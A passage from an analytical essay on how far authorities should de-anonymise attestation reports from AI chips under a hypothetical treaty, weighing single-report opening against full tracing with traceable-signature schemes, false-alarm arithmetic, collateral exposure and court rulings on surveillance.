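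Each chip report contains a unique nonce, and the report's contents go through the conversion together with the pseudonyms. A verifier that put the same report into two batches could therefore recognise it by its nonce and use it to link the batches. Garms and Lehmann acknowledge that unique messages allow this. To prevent this, the verifier would have to remove nonces and exact times before the conversion, but the converter sees only encrypted data and can't check that the verifier has done so.

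The scheme is also badly suited to finding the reports of one suspicious chip. Suppose verifier 1 has a suspicious report and wants the same chip's other reports from the past 30 days. It doesn't know which they are, so it has to submit all 300,000 reports it received in that time. The converter returns them in 10,000 groups of 30, one group per chip, so the verifier has linked every chip's reports to find one chip's. A trapdoor limited to verifier 1 and those 30 days would find the suspicious chip's 30 reports and leave the other 299,970 unlinked. The converter can limit the size of a batch, but it can't tell whether the verifier has a good reason to ask.

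For a small question, such as whether one chip produced five failed reports, the batch exposes much less. In some earlier schemes, a linking authority compares two signatures at a time, which takes ten comparisons for five reports but about 45 billion for 300,000.

### The verifier-by-day grid

In *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices*, Ge and Tate suggest hashing a server's name with the date to get the base. A chip then has a different pseudonym for each verifier on each day. The example chip reports once a day to each of 4 verifiers, so over 365 days it would use 1,460 pseudonyms, one for each report.

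| Cells that the authority opens for one chip | Reports exposed |
|---|---|
| One day at one verifier | 1 |
| 30 days at one verifier | 30 |
| 30 days at all four verifiers | 120 |
| One year at one verifier | 365 |

In Ge and Tate's scheme, a verifier can link all reports in the same cell without a complaint. This is harmless when there is only one, but a chip that reported every hour would have 24. A designer could prevent this by adapting Nakanishi and Funabiki's daily tokens, whose tags contain a fresh random number in every report. The public number for each day would become H(name, date), and the token for one cell would be

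H(name, date)^x

where x is the chip's tracing secret. To open days 100 to 129 at verifier 1, the authority would release 30 such tokens. The verifier can compute the hash itself, so the chip only has to prove that it used the right x. The authority still has x and can compute a token for any cell, so the grid limits what it gives away but not what it can do itself.

Using a separate token for each cell prevents anyone from combining two releases to open reports that neither was meant to cover. This would be possible if each chip had one secret per verifier and one per day, and the two were combined to make the key for a cell, just as it is with two hash chains running in opposite directions. If the authority opened days 100 to 129 at verifier 1 and days 200 to 229 at verifier 3, it would expose 120 reports instead of 60.

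The grid also depends on the chip using the right name for each verifier. If verifier 2 could present itself as verifier 1, the reports it received would carry tags made for verifier 1, and a release for verifier 1 would match them too. If all four verifiers agreed to share one name, the grid would no longer separate them. Camenisch leaves the choice of names to whoever runs the system. An agreement between states would need to fix the names, and the chip would have to check which verifier was requesting the report.

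A chip with a backdoor could defeat the grid entirely. Faonio and colleagues warn that corrupted hardware could hide identifying information in the random numbers of an otherwise valid signature, so anyone who knew the trick could recognise the chip's reports at every verifier. They propose a sanitiser that sits between the chip and the outside world and replaces the randomness in each signature. It holds no secrets and could run on a company's network gateway. Several parties could each run one in turn, and only one of the sanitisers would need good randomness. A state that used foreign AI chips might well want to run its own sanitiser.

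### Activity spread over several verifiers

If a trace at one verifier needs a complaint from that verifier, an operator can try to avoid traces by keeping every verifier from seeing anything wrong. Suppose a future agreement allows each chip 100 hours of restricted work a month, and each verifier receives reports only on the work done under its supervision. The operator uses one chip for 30 hours of restricted work under each of the four verifiers, for a total of 120 hours. No verifier sees more than 30, so nobody complains and the authority has no reason to release anything. This is the most serious objection to limiting traces by verifier, because a more precise trace doesn't help if no complaint is made to start it.

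The verifiers could link their reports without identifying the chips by sending a joint batch to Garms and Lehmann's converter. The 1,200,000 reports from 30 days would come back in 10,000 groups of 120 reports, one for each chip. The verifiers could then add up the hours in each group to find the chip with 120 hours. But they would also have linked every other chip's reports across all four archives, and they would still need an opening key or a trapdoor to find out whose chip it was. If they had removed the nonces beforehand, they might not know which of their original reports to open.

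A running total of each chip's hours would expose less. Camenisch's frequency check was designed to spot copied keys, but a checker shared by all four verifiers could also use it to limit work. The checker would issue each chip up to 100 certificates a month, each covering one hour of work, and the verifiers would reject work without a certificate. The operator could then use each chip for at most 100 accepted hours a month, however it divided them among the verifiers. The checker would know how many certificates each pseudonym had taken but couldn't link the certificates to the reports.

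The chip could also keep the total itself and prove to each verifier that it was below 100 hours. After the hundredth hour it could no longer produce the proof, so the verifier that received the next report would notice. The report should not give the exact figure, because two verifiers that both saw 73.42 hours on the same day could guess that their reports came from the same chip. This method doesn't require linking reports, but it does require a counter that the operator can't reset. The ration has a similar weakness, since an operator could do work that it never reported.

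None of these methods stops an operator from spreading work over its own chips. With 90 hours on each of 250 chips, it could run 22,500 hours of work while every chip stayed within the limit. If the agreement limits operators or whole training runs, someone has to add up the work of many chips. All of an operator's chips could share a second secret, which would let a checker total their hours under one pseudonym. But with only 40 operators, a rival that knew each company's rough size could probably guess which pseudonym belonged to which company.

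### When verifiers pool their archives

Verifiers that can't match pseudonyms can still compare everything else they know. Suppose each of 10,000 chips independently fails to report on one day in 100, on average. A chip then misses three or four days a year on average. About 100 chips miss any particular day, about one misses any particular pair of days, and the expected number missing any particular three days is 0.01. If verifier 1 and verifier 2 each have a pseudonym with gaps on days 57, 130 and 212, the two pseudonyms almost certainly belong to the same chip. The verifiers can then link the chip's 362 reports to verifier 1 with its 362 reports to verifier 2.

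In *Linking Anonymous Transactions*, Pashalidis and Meyer studied a related attack, in which organisations cooperate to link a user's pseudonyms in an anonymous credential system. They showed that the attack involves a problem as hard as listing every solution to a logical formula, which can take an enormous amount of computing. But they found that typical cases may be easy to solve, so operators shouldn't rely on the difficulty.

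Changing the tag every day makes such comparisons much harder. Verifier 1 would see 362 unrelated tags instead of one pseudonym with a year of history, and no tag would show which days the chip had missed. Even if the authority gave verifier 1 the tokens for a chip's whole year in its own archive, verifier 1 couldn't look for the same gaps in the other archives, because they would not be sorted by chip. A rare combination of firmware and driver versions could still identify the chip.

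An agreement could forbid verifiers from pooling their archives, but the operator couldn't tell whether they had obeyed, because copying data between verifiers doesn't involve the chip.

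## Who besides the suspect is exposed?

Limits on period and verifier reduce how many of the suspect's reports an authority gives out. But even a narrow disclosure can reveal something about operators whom nobody suspects, or about conduct that nobody has questioned. This collateral exposure takes four forms:

- The authority may identify other chips' reports, because it searches through them or because it suspects the wrong chip.
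- A trace finds the suspect's innocent reports along with the suspicious one.
- The reports may reveal something about cloud customers who rented the chip, its earlier or later owners, or users of other chips in the same machine.
- Once the authority has identified some operators' reports, other people may be able to work out who sent the rest.

Cryptographers have worked mostly on the first problem. A tracing trapdoor solves it only if the trapdoor belongs to the right chip, and Reveal doesn't prove this in the 2004 scheme. In Blazy and Pointcheval's *Traceable Signature with Stepping Capabilities* (2012), the opening authority releases each tracing key with a proof that the key belongs to the named member, and the agents attach a proof to each result. Anyone can check both proofs.

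### The suspect's other reports

Suppose an operator ran altered firmware on one chip for three days, and the chip sent 12 reports in that time. A trace of the whole year finds these 12 reports and 1,448 others. Those other reports show how quickly the operator installed updates and on which days the chip was switched off, neither of which is related to the violation.

An operator who broke the rules has a weaker claim to privacy than one who didn't. But the 1,448 reports may also concern people who had no part in the violation.

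### Customers and owners

Cloud companies rent out their chips, and a report can describe the customer's software as well as the chip. According to Intel (2026), a GPU can't fully protect confidential data by itself. It depends on a confidential virtual machine, a rented software environment that the main processor shields from the rest of the server. Intel prefers to check both together and return one signed token with claims about each. Anyone who learns which GPU such a token describes also gets the claims about the virtual machine that was using it.

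Suppose 12 customers rent a chip for a month each, and the authority suspects the one who had it in June. A trace of the whole year finds 1,460 reports, 120 of them from June. The other 1,340 describe the machine while the 11 other customers were using it. Limiting the trace to June would protect those customers. Opening a single report would reveal at most one customer's use of the chip.

A sale causes a similar problem. If the owner sells the chip after the first 200 days of the year, the seller accounts for 800 of the year's reports and the buyer for 660. Releasing a plain trapdoor because of something the buyer did also exposes the seller's 800 reports. If the seller was the suspect, the trapdoor exposes the buyer's 660 and every later report. If an authority released the trapdoor before the sale, the buyer may not know.

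The identities in today's GPUs can easily last longer than one owner keeps the chip. In Intel's sample token, the certificate chain for the GPU's own report expires on 31 December 9999, while those for the driver and firmware reference values expire in 2027. An anonymous design could require a chip to rejoin the group with a new credential each time it is sold. Smugglers would presumably skip that step, so the old trapdoor would still apply to their customers' chips.

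### Eight chips in one machine

AI servers often contain several GPUs, which can send their evidence together. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs per request. In the sample token, each GPU has its own ueid, but all share the same nonce. The token gives one overall result for the request.

If the GPUs used group signatures instead, the shared nonce would still show that their reports came from the same request. Opening one report would identify the chip that signed it and reveal which operator was probably behind the other seven reports, but not which chip signed each of them. If different customers were renting the GPUs in that machine, the authority would also learn that they shared a server.

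The switches that connect the GPUs can also help identify a machine. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a test of a machine with eight GPUs and four switches. The software uses one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, then checks that the connections between them match the expected layout. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists a ueid for the switch and an optional field for its physical interfaces to GPUs. A verifier that received these fields every day could recognise the machine without recognising any GPU's signature.

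Suppose the traced chip always reports with the same seven neighbours. Tracing the chip through the year reveals its 1,460 reports and links them to 10,220 reports from the neighbours. The authority can then attribute all 11,680 reports to one operator, although it suspected only one chip.

Separate nonces and separate submissions would remove some of these links. But a verifier checking the connections has to know which chips and switches belong together. A designer could instead treat the machine as the signer and give it one anonymous credential. Opening a report would then identify the machine, so an authority could no longer trace one chip without tracing its neighbours.

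### A false alarm in every 10,000 reports

The exposure so far starts from a justified suspicion. Suppose instead that the verifiers wrongly flag 0.01% of honest reports, at random. This rate is invented, like the fleet. Of the year's 14,600,000 reports, they would flag 1,460, or about four a day. (By coincidence, this is also the number of reports that one chip sends in a year.)

If the authority opens each flagged report, it exposes 1,460 reports. If it traces each flagged chip through the whole year, the total depends on how many different chips get a false flag:

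1. One report avoids a false flag with a probability of 0.9999.
2. All 1,460 of a chip's reports avoid one with a probability of 0.9999^1460, or about 0.864.
3. About 13.6% of the 10,000 chips therefore get at least one false flag, which is about 1,358 chips.
4. Each of these chips has 1,460 reports in the archive, so the authority exposes about 1.98 million.

| | Open each flagged report | Trace each flagged chip for the year |
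|---|---|---|
| Chips named | About 1,358 | About 1,358 |
| Reports exposed | 1,460 | About 1,980,000 |
| Share of the archive | 0.01% | 13.6% |
| Operators affected | 40 | 40 |
| Reports exposed per operator | About 37 | About 49,600 |

Tracing exposes more than 1,300 times as many reports, but both methods identify the same chips and almost certainly affect all 40 operators. A treaty council that counted only chips or operators would therefore consider the two methods equally intrusive.

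Limiting the traces would greatly reduce the number of reports exposed. If each trace covered only 30 days at the verifier that raised the flag, the authority would expose at most 43,800 reports, or about 1,100 per operator.

False alarms expose many more reports when chips report together. If every chip reported in a fixed group of eight, each group would have a 0.9999^11,680, or about 31%, chance of getting through the year without a false flag. The other 69% of groups would each contain at least one traced chip. By following the links between neighbours, the authority could find the operator behind about 10 million of the 14.6 million reports.

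### When the errors come in clusters

Real errors may not be random, because a failing chip could produce many of them. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) proposes a way to locate calculation faults in GPUs, so that a data centre can compare each GPU's fault rate with the fleet's and take a failing one out of service. Calculation faults differ from attestation errors, but a defect could cause either kind repeatedly.

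A software update can cause false alarms about many chips at once. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that an update changes a computer's measurements, which monitoring systems then report as a violation. Security patches do this often, because many computers install them automatically. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected updates caused false alarms in Keylime, an open-source system that checks servers while they run. Both works concern operating systems, but verifiers also compare a GPU's measurements with reference values, so outdated values could cause the same false alarms.

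Every row of the table has 1,460 false flags, and only their distribution differs. In the last row, one verifier has not yet received the new reference values, so it rejects a single report from each of 1,460 updated chips.

| Source of the 1,460 false flags | Chips flagged | Reports exposed by opening | Reports exposed by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | About 1,358 | 1,460 | About 1,980,000 |
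| Ten failing chips with 146 flags each | 10 | 1,460 | 14,600 |
| An update, with one flag per chip | 1,460 | 1,460 | 2,131,600 |

Opening exposes the same number of reports in every case, while the number exposed by tracing varies by a factor of 146. An update could cause far more than 1,460 flags. If all 10,000 chips installed it on the same day and none of the four verifiers had the new values, the verifiers would raise 40,000 flags. An authority that traced every flagged chip would then expose the entire archive.

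A verifier can recognise an update error without identifying anyone, because all the flagged reports list the same new version. Ten failing chips are harder to spot, because a verifier with anonymous reports can't tell that 1,460 flags come from ten chips. The system for locating calculation faults avoids this problem by attaching a device identifier to every fault. With anonymous reports, the authority could open a few dozen and see the same chips recur. A yes-or-no check of whether two reports share a signer, like the one in the vehicle system, would reveal the pattern without naming the chips.

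Preventing the false flags would be better still. The 2021 work does this by attaching signatures to updated files, which let a monitoring system verify the changes. This way, 99.76% of the packages in Alpine Linux's main and community collections could be installed safely. Making the check more lenient would be riskier, since Ruffin and colleagues also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers avoid detection.

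### Three operators and one trace

A trace can also expose an operator whose reports the authority never traces. Suppose three operators with 250 chips each send one verifier a daily report from every chip for 30 days. Each operator sends 7,500 reports, so the archive holds 22,500. All three operators can read the archive, as members of a treaty body might. The authority then traces all of operator 3's chips and announces which reports came from them.

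Operator 1 knows which 7,500 reports it sent. If it removes these and the 7,500 from operator 3, the remaining 7,500 must belong to operator 2. Operator 2 can identify operator 1's reports in the same way. The verifier can't do this alone, because it can't tell the two remaining operators apart, but either of them could give it the missing information.

Operator 1 can see how many chips operator 2 runs, which firmware they use and on which days some of them sent no reports, though it still doesn't know which chip signed each report. If operator 2 is a rival state, these facts are much of what the anonymity was meant to hide.

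The signatures still provide the anonymity they were designed for. Blazy and Pointcheval's definition, like the 2004 one, requires only that nobody can tell which of two honest, untraced members signed. Nobody can tell which of operator 2's 250 chips signed a given report, but this does little for operator 2 because all 250 belong to it.

Opening a single report has a much smaller effect. Before any disclosure, operator 1 knows that each of 15,000 reports came from one of the other two operators. If the authority opens one of operator 3's reports, operator 1 still can't tell which of the two sent each of the remaining 14,999.

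Elimination is also harder in a larger group. With 40 operators, tracing all of one operator's chips leaves operator 1 with 38 candidates for each remaining report instead of 39. But if only three operators use a certain chip model and the reports name the model, those three form a small group of their own. Allied operators can also shrink a group by sharing their records. If 38 of the 40 did so, tracing all the chips of either remaining operator would let the allies identify the other's reports as well.

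An authority can reduce the risk by keeping the results of a trace secret and not letting operators read the archive. This doesn't work if the authority publishes the trapdoors to revoke the chips, because anyone with a copy of the archive can then run the trace.

### Claiming a report

An operator who learns that a verifier has wrongly flagged one of its reports can respond without waiting for the authority to open it. In Kiayias and colleagues' scheme, a signer can claim a report by proving that it produced the signature, and it doesn't need to store the random numbers it used for each one. The operator could claim the flagged report and show the maintenance records for that day, and the chip's other 1,459 reports would stay anonymous.

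A claim is useful only if nobody else can make it. Sakai and colleagues point out that the 2004 security requirement for claiming doesn't cover a malicious member who falsely claims an honest member's signature. They also describe a danger from stolen keys in schemes without opening soundness. A thief with a chip's key could produce a proof that the chip had signed any earlier report in the archive, including reports from other chips. A single theft could make an operator answer for years of other operators' conduct.

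### Denying a report

If suspicion falls on an operator that didn't sign the report, it needs the opposite proof. Blazy and Pointcheval added such denials to traceable signatures. In their scheme, each chip has a secret y, and its entry in the enrolment list contains g1^y. For each report, the chip picks a random number z and publishes g1^z, g2^z and an identifier

ID = g1^(1/(z + y))

where g1 and g2 are public. To claim or deny a report, the chip picks another random number d and publishes

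c1 = g2^(d·y)

c2 = g2^(d·z)

c3 = g2^d

Here z is the number behind the report in question, and a chip that didn't sign the report can compute c2 from the published g2^z. Anyone can use a pairing, the function that multiplies exponents, to check that c1 contains the y from the chip's enrolment entry and that c2 contains the z from the report. The last test is whether

e(ID, c1·c2) = e(g1, c3)

The product c1·c2 has the exponent d(y + z). If the chip signed the report, pairing the product with ID cancels y + z and leaves d, so the two sides match, but they don't match if another chip signed it.

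This example uses only the exponents, modulo 11. Chip A has y = 3 and signs a report with z = 4. The exponent of ID is 1/7, which is 8, because 7 × 8 = 56, or 1 modulo 11. To claim the report, chip A picks d = 2. Its c1 and c2 have the exponents 6 and 8, which add up to 14, or 3 modulo 11. Pairing with ID gives 8 × 3 = 24, or 2 modulo 11, which matches d.

The operator of chip B, which has y = 5, wants to deny the same report. With d = 2, the chip's c1 and c2 have exponents 10 and 8, which add to 18, or 7 modulo 11. Pairing with ID gives 8 × 7 = 56, which is 1 modulo 11 and doesn't match. The operator can't choose the result, because the first two checks fix the values of y and z.

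This depends on a correct enrolment list, so Blazy and Pointcheval expect the group manager to sign every row. A claim or denial doesn't prove that the operator made it, because anyone with the chip's tracing key can compute the same values. The scheme also offers a slower version that only the chip can produce. Their proof of anonymity covers only attackers who can't request openings, traces, claims or denials. An operator that planned to deny reports regularly would want a stronger proof, to be sure its denials didn't help anyone recognise its other reports.

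In *Traceable Group Encryption*, Libert, Yung and colleagues apply tracing to encrypted messages with hidden recipients. Members can issue denials here too, showing investigators that a suspicious message wasn't meant for them without giving up their private keys. The researchers say this feature can also be added to traceable signatures.

The authority can also clear an operator. With an ordinary group signature, it would have to open the report and name the real signer to show that the operator did not sign. *Group Signature with Deniability* (Ishida, Emura and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme that lets the authority prove that a named member did not sign, without revealing who did. Each proof consists of 96 group elements, about twice as many as a signature in the scheme it extends. To clear an operator with 250 chips, the authority would have to produce 250 proofs, totaling 24,000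 elements.

If a thief copied a chip's key and signed a report with it, neither kind of denial would help the honest operator, because the proof would correctly show that the chip's key made the signature.

### Does silence become suspicious?

Suppose a verifier publishes a suspicious report, and 35 of the 40 operators prove that none of their chips signed it. The other five say nothing. If every operator was equally likely to have signed, the probability for each silent operator rises from 1 in 40 to 1 in 5. It rises because the 35 proofs eliminate the other candidates, even if nobody treats silence as an admission of guilt. If four of the remaining five then prove the same, the last operator is identified without anyone using the opening key.

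Each denial protects the operator that makes it but increases suspicion of those that stay silent. The authority's denials have the same effect, since clearing 39 of 40 operators identifies the last one.

An operator can have good reasons not to answer. A denial in Blazy and Pointcheval's scheme names the chip, so a state that wanted to clear all 250 of its chips would have to give its rivals a list of those chips' enrolment entries. A broken or scrapped chip can't produce a denial. An operator might also stay silent to protect an ally that would otherwise be among the last few candidates.

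Park and Sealfon (2019), in *It wasn't me! Repudiability and (Un)claimability of Ring Signatures*, consider whether group members should be able to prove that they did not sign. In a ring signature, the signer hides in a group it chooses, and no authority can open the signature to identify the signer. An innocent member may want to clear its name, but if an employer or an authoritarian government can force people to prove whether they signed, members may be safer when nobody can prove it. Park and Sealfon construct a scheme in which any member can produce convincing fake records of having made a signature, so the real signer's records don't prove who signed.

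Traceable signatures can't offer this protection, because each chip holds a secret that can be used to identify its own reports. A government could pressure an operator to use that secret even if the official software didn't support denials. An agreement could forbid verifiers from asking for denials and from treating a refusal as evidence. That would probably restrain a domestic regulator, but a rival state could still count the operators that had volunteered denials.

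Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID makes denial routine by requiring the chip, in every new report, to deny anonymously that it made any of the signatures on the revocation list. Honest operators don't have to decide whether to issue a denial, and their denials don't identify their chips. If the scheme shut out the guilty chip, a verifier that had been receiving reports from 10,000 chips would see only that one report was missing each day.

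## How much disclosure does each kind of suspicion call for?

How far a disclosure should reach depends on what the authority is trying to find out. It may want to know which chip sent a report. If it instead wants to know where a chip is, who holds its key, or how much work many chips did together, opening a report may not help at all. The five cases below use the example fleet, in which each of 10,000 chips sends one report a day to each of four verifiers.

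### One report with forbidden firmware

Verifier 1 receives a report that lists a firmware version the rules forbid. The authority needs to open only that report to learn which chip ran the firmware, so that somebody can inspect the chip.

The verifier could reject the report, or check whether it came from the same chip as an earlier bad one. Either step would reveal less than opening the report, but the authority wouldn't know which chip to inspect.

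The authority may also want to know how long the chip ran the forbidden version. This usually doesn't require a trace, because every report lists the chip's firmware version. If the archives hold 12 reports with the forbidden version, the authority can open those 12 and leave the chip's other 1,448 reports unopened. A trace would help if the chip might have skipped some reports, since only a trace shows the gaps. Even then, it would only need to cover the days around those 12 reports.

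### A chip moved to a barred country

Suppose the authority hears that a particular chip, sold to a company in Malaysia, is now in China. It already knows the chip's identity but needs its location, which today's signed reports don't include. To check whether the chip is in China, the narrowest sufficient disclosure is one new report, in which the chip identifies itself in reply to a timed signal.

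Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how this works. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so light needs almost 17 milliseconds for the round trip. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because the network may be slow.

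The authority could limit its question to whether the chip had sent any reports that week, but the answer wouldn't show where the chip was, because a chip in Shenzhen can send reports to a verifier anywhere. Even the timed signal would miss a chip that had left and come back. To find out when the chip moved, the authority would have to trace it from its last confirmed inspection, and the trace would help only if the verifiers had recorded response times or network addresses. If the chip no longer responds, a trace can show when it stopped responding but not where it went.

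### A copied signing key

If someone has copied a chip's key, two machines may be signing reports as the same chip. The authority can check for this by tracing the chip for one day at all four verifiers. The chip should have sent four reports that day, so if the trace finds eight, a second machine is probably using the key.

Opening one report would identify the chip but wouldn't reveal the second machine. A trace at one verifier would miss a copy that reported only to the others. A careful thief might use the copy only when the real chip was switched off, which would keep the total at four. The authority would then need a longer trace to look for contradictions, such as firmware that keeps changing back and forth.

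The authority also has to find out when the copying began, because it can't trust reports signed with the key after that date. The whole history would show this, but separate daily tokens can answer the question with much less:

1. The authority traces one day in the middle of the year.
2. If it finds duplicates, the copying had already begun, so it looks in the first half. If not, it looks in the second half.
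3. It traces the middle day of that half and continues in the same way.

Nine such traces are enough to find the first day with duplicates in a year. They expose 36 of the real chip's reports instead of 1,460, plus whatever the copy signed on those nine days. This works only if the thief used the copy every day from then on, because a later day without duplicates would send the search in the wrong direction. The operator may well be the victim of the theft, which is another reason to expose as little as possible.

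### A training run over the limit

Suppose that an agreement limits each training run to 150,000 chip-hours and that future reports state how many hours a chip has worked. One operator is suspected of running all 250 of its chips around the clock for 30 days, which would total 180,000 chip-hours.

The narrowest disclosure that answers the question is the run's total, or just a proof that the total is above or below the limit. If the operator's chips added up their hours under a shared pseudonym, a checker could get this answer without identifying any reports, but would still have to make sure that every chip was included.

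If the operator divided the work equally among the four verifiers, the total from any one of them would be only 45,000 hours. A trace of one chip would show 720 hours, so to prove that the run broke the limit, the authority would have to trace at least 209 chips, which have 25,080 reports in total. Releasing one chip's whole history would expose 1,460 reports without showing whether the run broke the limit.

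### A chip sold during the suspect period

Suppose the authority is suspicious of how a chip was used from day 190 to day 209, and the chip's owner sold it at the end of day 199. The authority needs to know which owner was responsible. If the suspicion rests on one dated report, the authority can open that report and compare its date with the date of sale.

If the authority needs a trace, it can start with the ten days before the sale, which cover 40 of the seller's reports. It needs the buyer's 40 reports only if the breach was still going on when the chip changed hands.

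A trace that stopped at the sale would miss a breach that the buyer continued. It would also rely on the date in the contract, which a smuggler could have made up. A sudden change in firmware or in the chip's reporting times might reveal the real handover, but the authority would see it only if the trace included a few days of reports from each owner.

### Names and histories in court

Courts have similarly had to consider whether finding out who did one thing is as serious as reconstructing what someone did over a longer period.

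In France, copyright holders collect the internet addresses that people use to share pirated works, and a public authority called Hadopi asks internet providers for the names behind those addresses. The Court of Justice of the European Union allowed this under certain conditions in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (April 2024). Providers must keep names, addresses and other traffic data strictly separate, so that nobody can use the stored data to build a profile. Hadopi may use an address only to identify its holder, and its officials may not track what else that person does online.

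The court's Advocate General, who gives judges an independent opinion, had made the same distinction. He argued that Hadopi links a person to one file at one moment and can't reconstruct the person's browsing, IEU Monitoring reported. That distinction is close to the one between opening one report on a chip and tracing the chip's whole history.

The court was stricter about repeat offenders. Hadopi sends two warnings before it takes legal action over a third violation. By then it may have the titles of several works, which together could reveal something about the person's private life. The court therefore required an independent review before officials link a repeat offender's name to those titles. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), a commentary from a network of digital rights groups, points out that the court considered the third stage potentially serious, but not the first two. So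 an authority that opens a chip's reports one at a time should consider what they reveal together.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 12,898 location points for a robbery suspect's phone, covering 127 days, according to the text of the ruling on FindLaw. The US Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, so the government generally needs a warrant. The court didn't decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

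The Supreme Court of the United States returned to that question in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police searching for a bank robber had asked Google for data on phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google gave them an hour of anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of data on nine of those users, and finally the names of three. The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search. The court disagreed, because even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

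The court sent the question of whether the search was lawful back to the appeals court. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects Chatrie to gain nothing, because courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether a valid geofence warrant is possible.

The American ruling seems stricter about short disclosures than the European one, but the two courts considered different data. Google recorded a phone's location about every two minutes, so two hours of data could contain around 60 locations, which is more like a short trace than one opened report. The American court was also deciding only whether the Fourth Amendment applied, so the length of a record can still matter when a court decides whether a warrant is specific enough.

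The court said that taking only a few hours of data does little to ease concern about surveillance if the government can choose those hours from a database that covers everything. This reasoning applies quite directly to chips, because an authority that holds a chip's tracing secret has the same power. It may release tokens for only 30 days, but it can still trace the other 335 days of the year. In July 2025, Google moved the location records from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. A designer could likewise keep the tracing secret only in the chip, but the authority would then need the operator's cooperation for every trace.

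The comparison with phone users has limits. The judges were worried about people's health, politics and private lives, while most chip operators are companies with trade secrets or states with security programmes. The *Carpenter* ruling expressly doesn't address other business records that happen to reveal location, or data collection involving foreign affairs or national security. Much chip verification would fall into one of those categories.

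Disclosing a longer record may not do more harm. One opened report could seriously harm a state if it linked a chip to a secret facility, while a year of reports from an ordinary data centre might reveal little of importance. Companies can also accept disclosure as a condition of buying chips, whereas people can hardly do without a phone. An agreement on AI chips could borrow the courts' distinction between a name and a history, but its parties would have to judge for themselves how much harm each disclosure would do.

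### The argument for tracing everything

One argument for releasing a chip's whole history is that one breach suggests others. This applies well to smuggling, which is often organised. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a 2026 news report, cites Senator Mike Rounds' office as reporting at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. People who run such a network have probably broken the rules more than once.

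One objection to full tracing is that most suspicions may be mistakes. At the false-alarm rate assumed earlier, verifiers wrongly flag 1,460 honest reports a year. If one chip broke the rules and 12 of its reports were flagged, fewer than 1% of all flags would be genuine. The authority could address this by confirming the breach before tracing the chip's history. That works well for deliberate breaches, but the other breaches may involve different chips. Finding one smuggled chip is a good reason to check the rest of the shipment, but a weaker reason to read everything that chip reported before the smugglers got it.

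Supporters also argue that only a history can show a pattern. In *Carpenter*, an FBI agent used the phone records to place the suspect near four of the robberies. Four matches were much harder to dismiss as coincidence than one would have been.

However, investigators knew when the gang had robbed each of the nine stores. The phone produced an average of 101 location points a day, so two hours of data around each robbery would have come to about 76 points instead of 12,898, and might have shown the same four matches.

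However, an authority doesn't always know which dates to check. If a chip stops sending reports whenever it does forbidden work, none of its reports will look wrong, and only a trace would show the missing days. The authority could trace the chip on 30 random days of the year. If the chip had been silent on 36 days, the chance of finding at least one of them would be about 96%. If it had been silent on only three, the chance would be about 23%. A full trace is therefore most useful for rare misconduct on unknown dates. But chips that do no forbidden work also fail sometimes. At the failure rate assumed earlier, three missing days in a year would be normal, so even a full trace might prove little.

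A moral argument for full tracing is that a wrongdoer's other reports deserve no protection, but some of those reports may describe customers or other owners who did nothing wrong. Supporters could reply that operators can agree beforehand to lose their anonymity after a confirmed breach. That would be fair for an operator's own work, but it wouldn't justify exposing a customer who rented the chip months earlier or tracing the next owner.

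### The argument for narrow disclosure

The case for narrow disclosure begins with the idea that an authority should learn only what it needs to answer its question. Critics can object that investigators often don't know what they need until they see it. The investigation in *Carpenter* began when a man confessed and gave the FBI some of his accomplices' phone numbers, and his call records led agents to more numbers. But this example also supports the reply that an authority can start with a small request and use the answer to decide what to ask for next.

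Another reason to start small is that an authority can widen a disclosure later but can't make verifiers forget what they have learned. The most serious objection is that evidence may disappear before the disclosure is widened. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, raises a similar problem with physical inspections. The version of the US bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic" audits, which might give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice.

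Delay could also affect signed reports. If an issuer erases tracing secrets after 90 days and a breach happened 85 days ago, the authority has only five days left to trace it. But the issuer can preserve those secrets without releasing them, and the verifiers can stop deleting their archived reports, which the operator can't destroy. The authority then has time for the narrower steps.

The operator can still wipe or move the chip itself, which is a reason to inspect it soon after opening a report. Tracing more reports wouldn't stop the operator from doing this.

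Advocates of narrow disclosure also assume that several small disclosures do less harm than one large one, which may be wrong if small disclosures become cheap and routine. La Quadrature du Net, which brought the case, makes this objection to the European ruling in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024), saying the court has authorised mass, automated access to people's identities. EDRi says Hadopi sends internet providers several million requests a year, and argues that slower, more expensive methods would have forced the authority to concentrate on the worst offenders.

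If an authority opened all four of a chip's reports every day for a year, it would learn as much as from a full trace. An agreement could prevent this by counting all disclosures about a chip together and treating repeated openings as a trace. In *Chatrie*, the court saw a similar problem with allowing short searches without a warrant. It asked whether police who could take six hours of data without one could take six more after a half-hour break.

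### Widening in stages

An authority can combine the two approaches by starting with a small disclosure and asking for more if it finds something. Suppose verifier 1 flags five failed checks within 30 days.

1. The authority asks whether all five reports came from the same chip, without learning which one. If they came from five chips that had just installed an update, it can stop here.
2. If they came from one chip, the authority opens one report. Because it knows the five are linked, it now knows who signed all of them.
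3. If an inspection or the operator's answer confirms that something is wrong, the authority traces the chip for those 30 days. It starts with verifier 1 and includes the other verifiers if it needs them.
4. The authority traces the whole history only if the window shows that the misconduct probably began earlier and it can't narrow down the dates.

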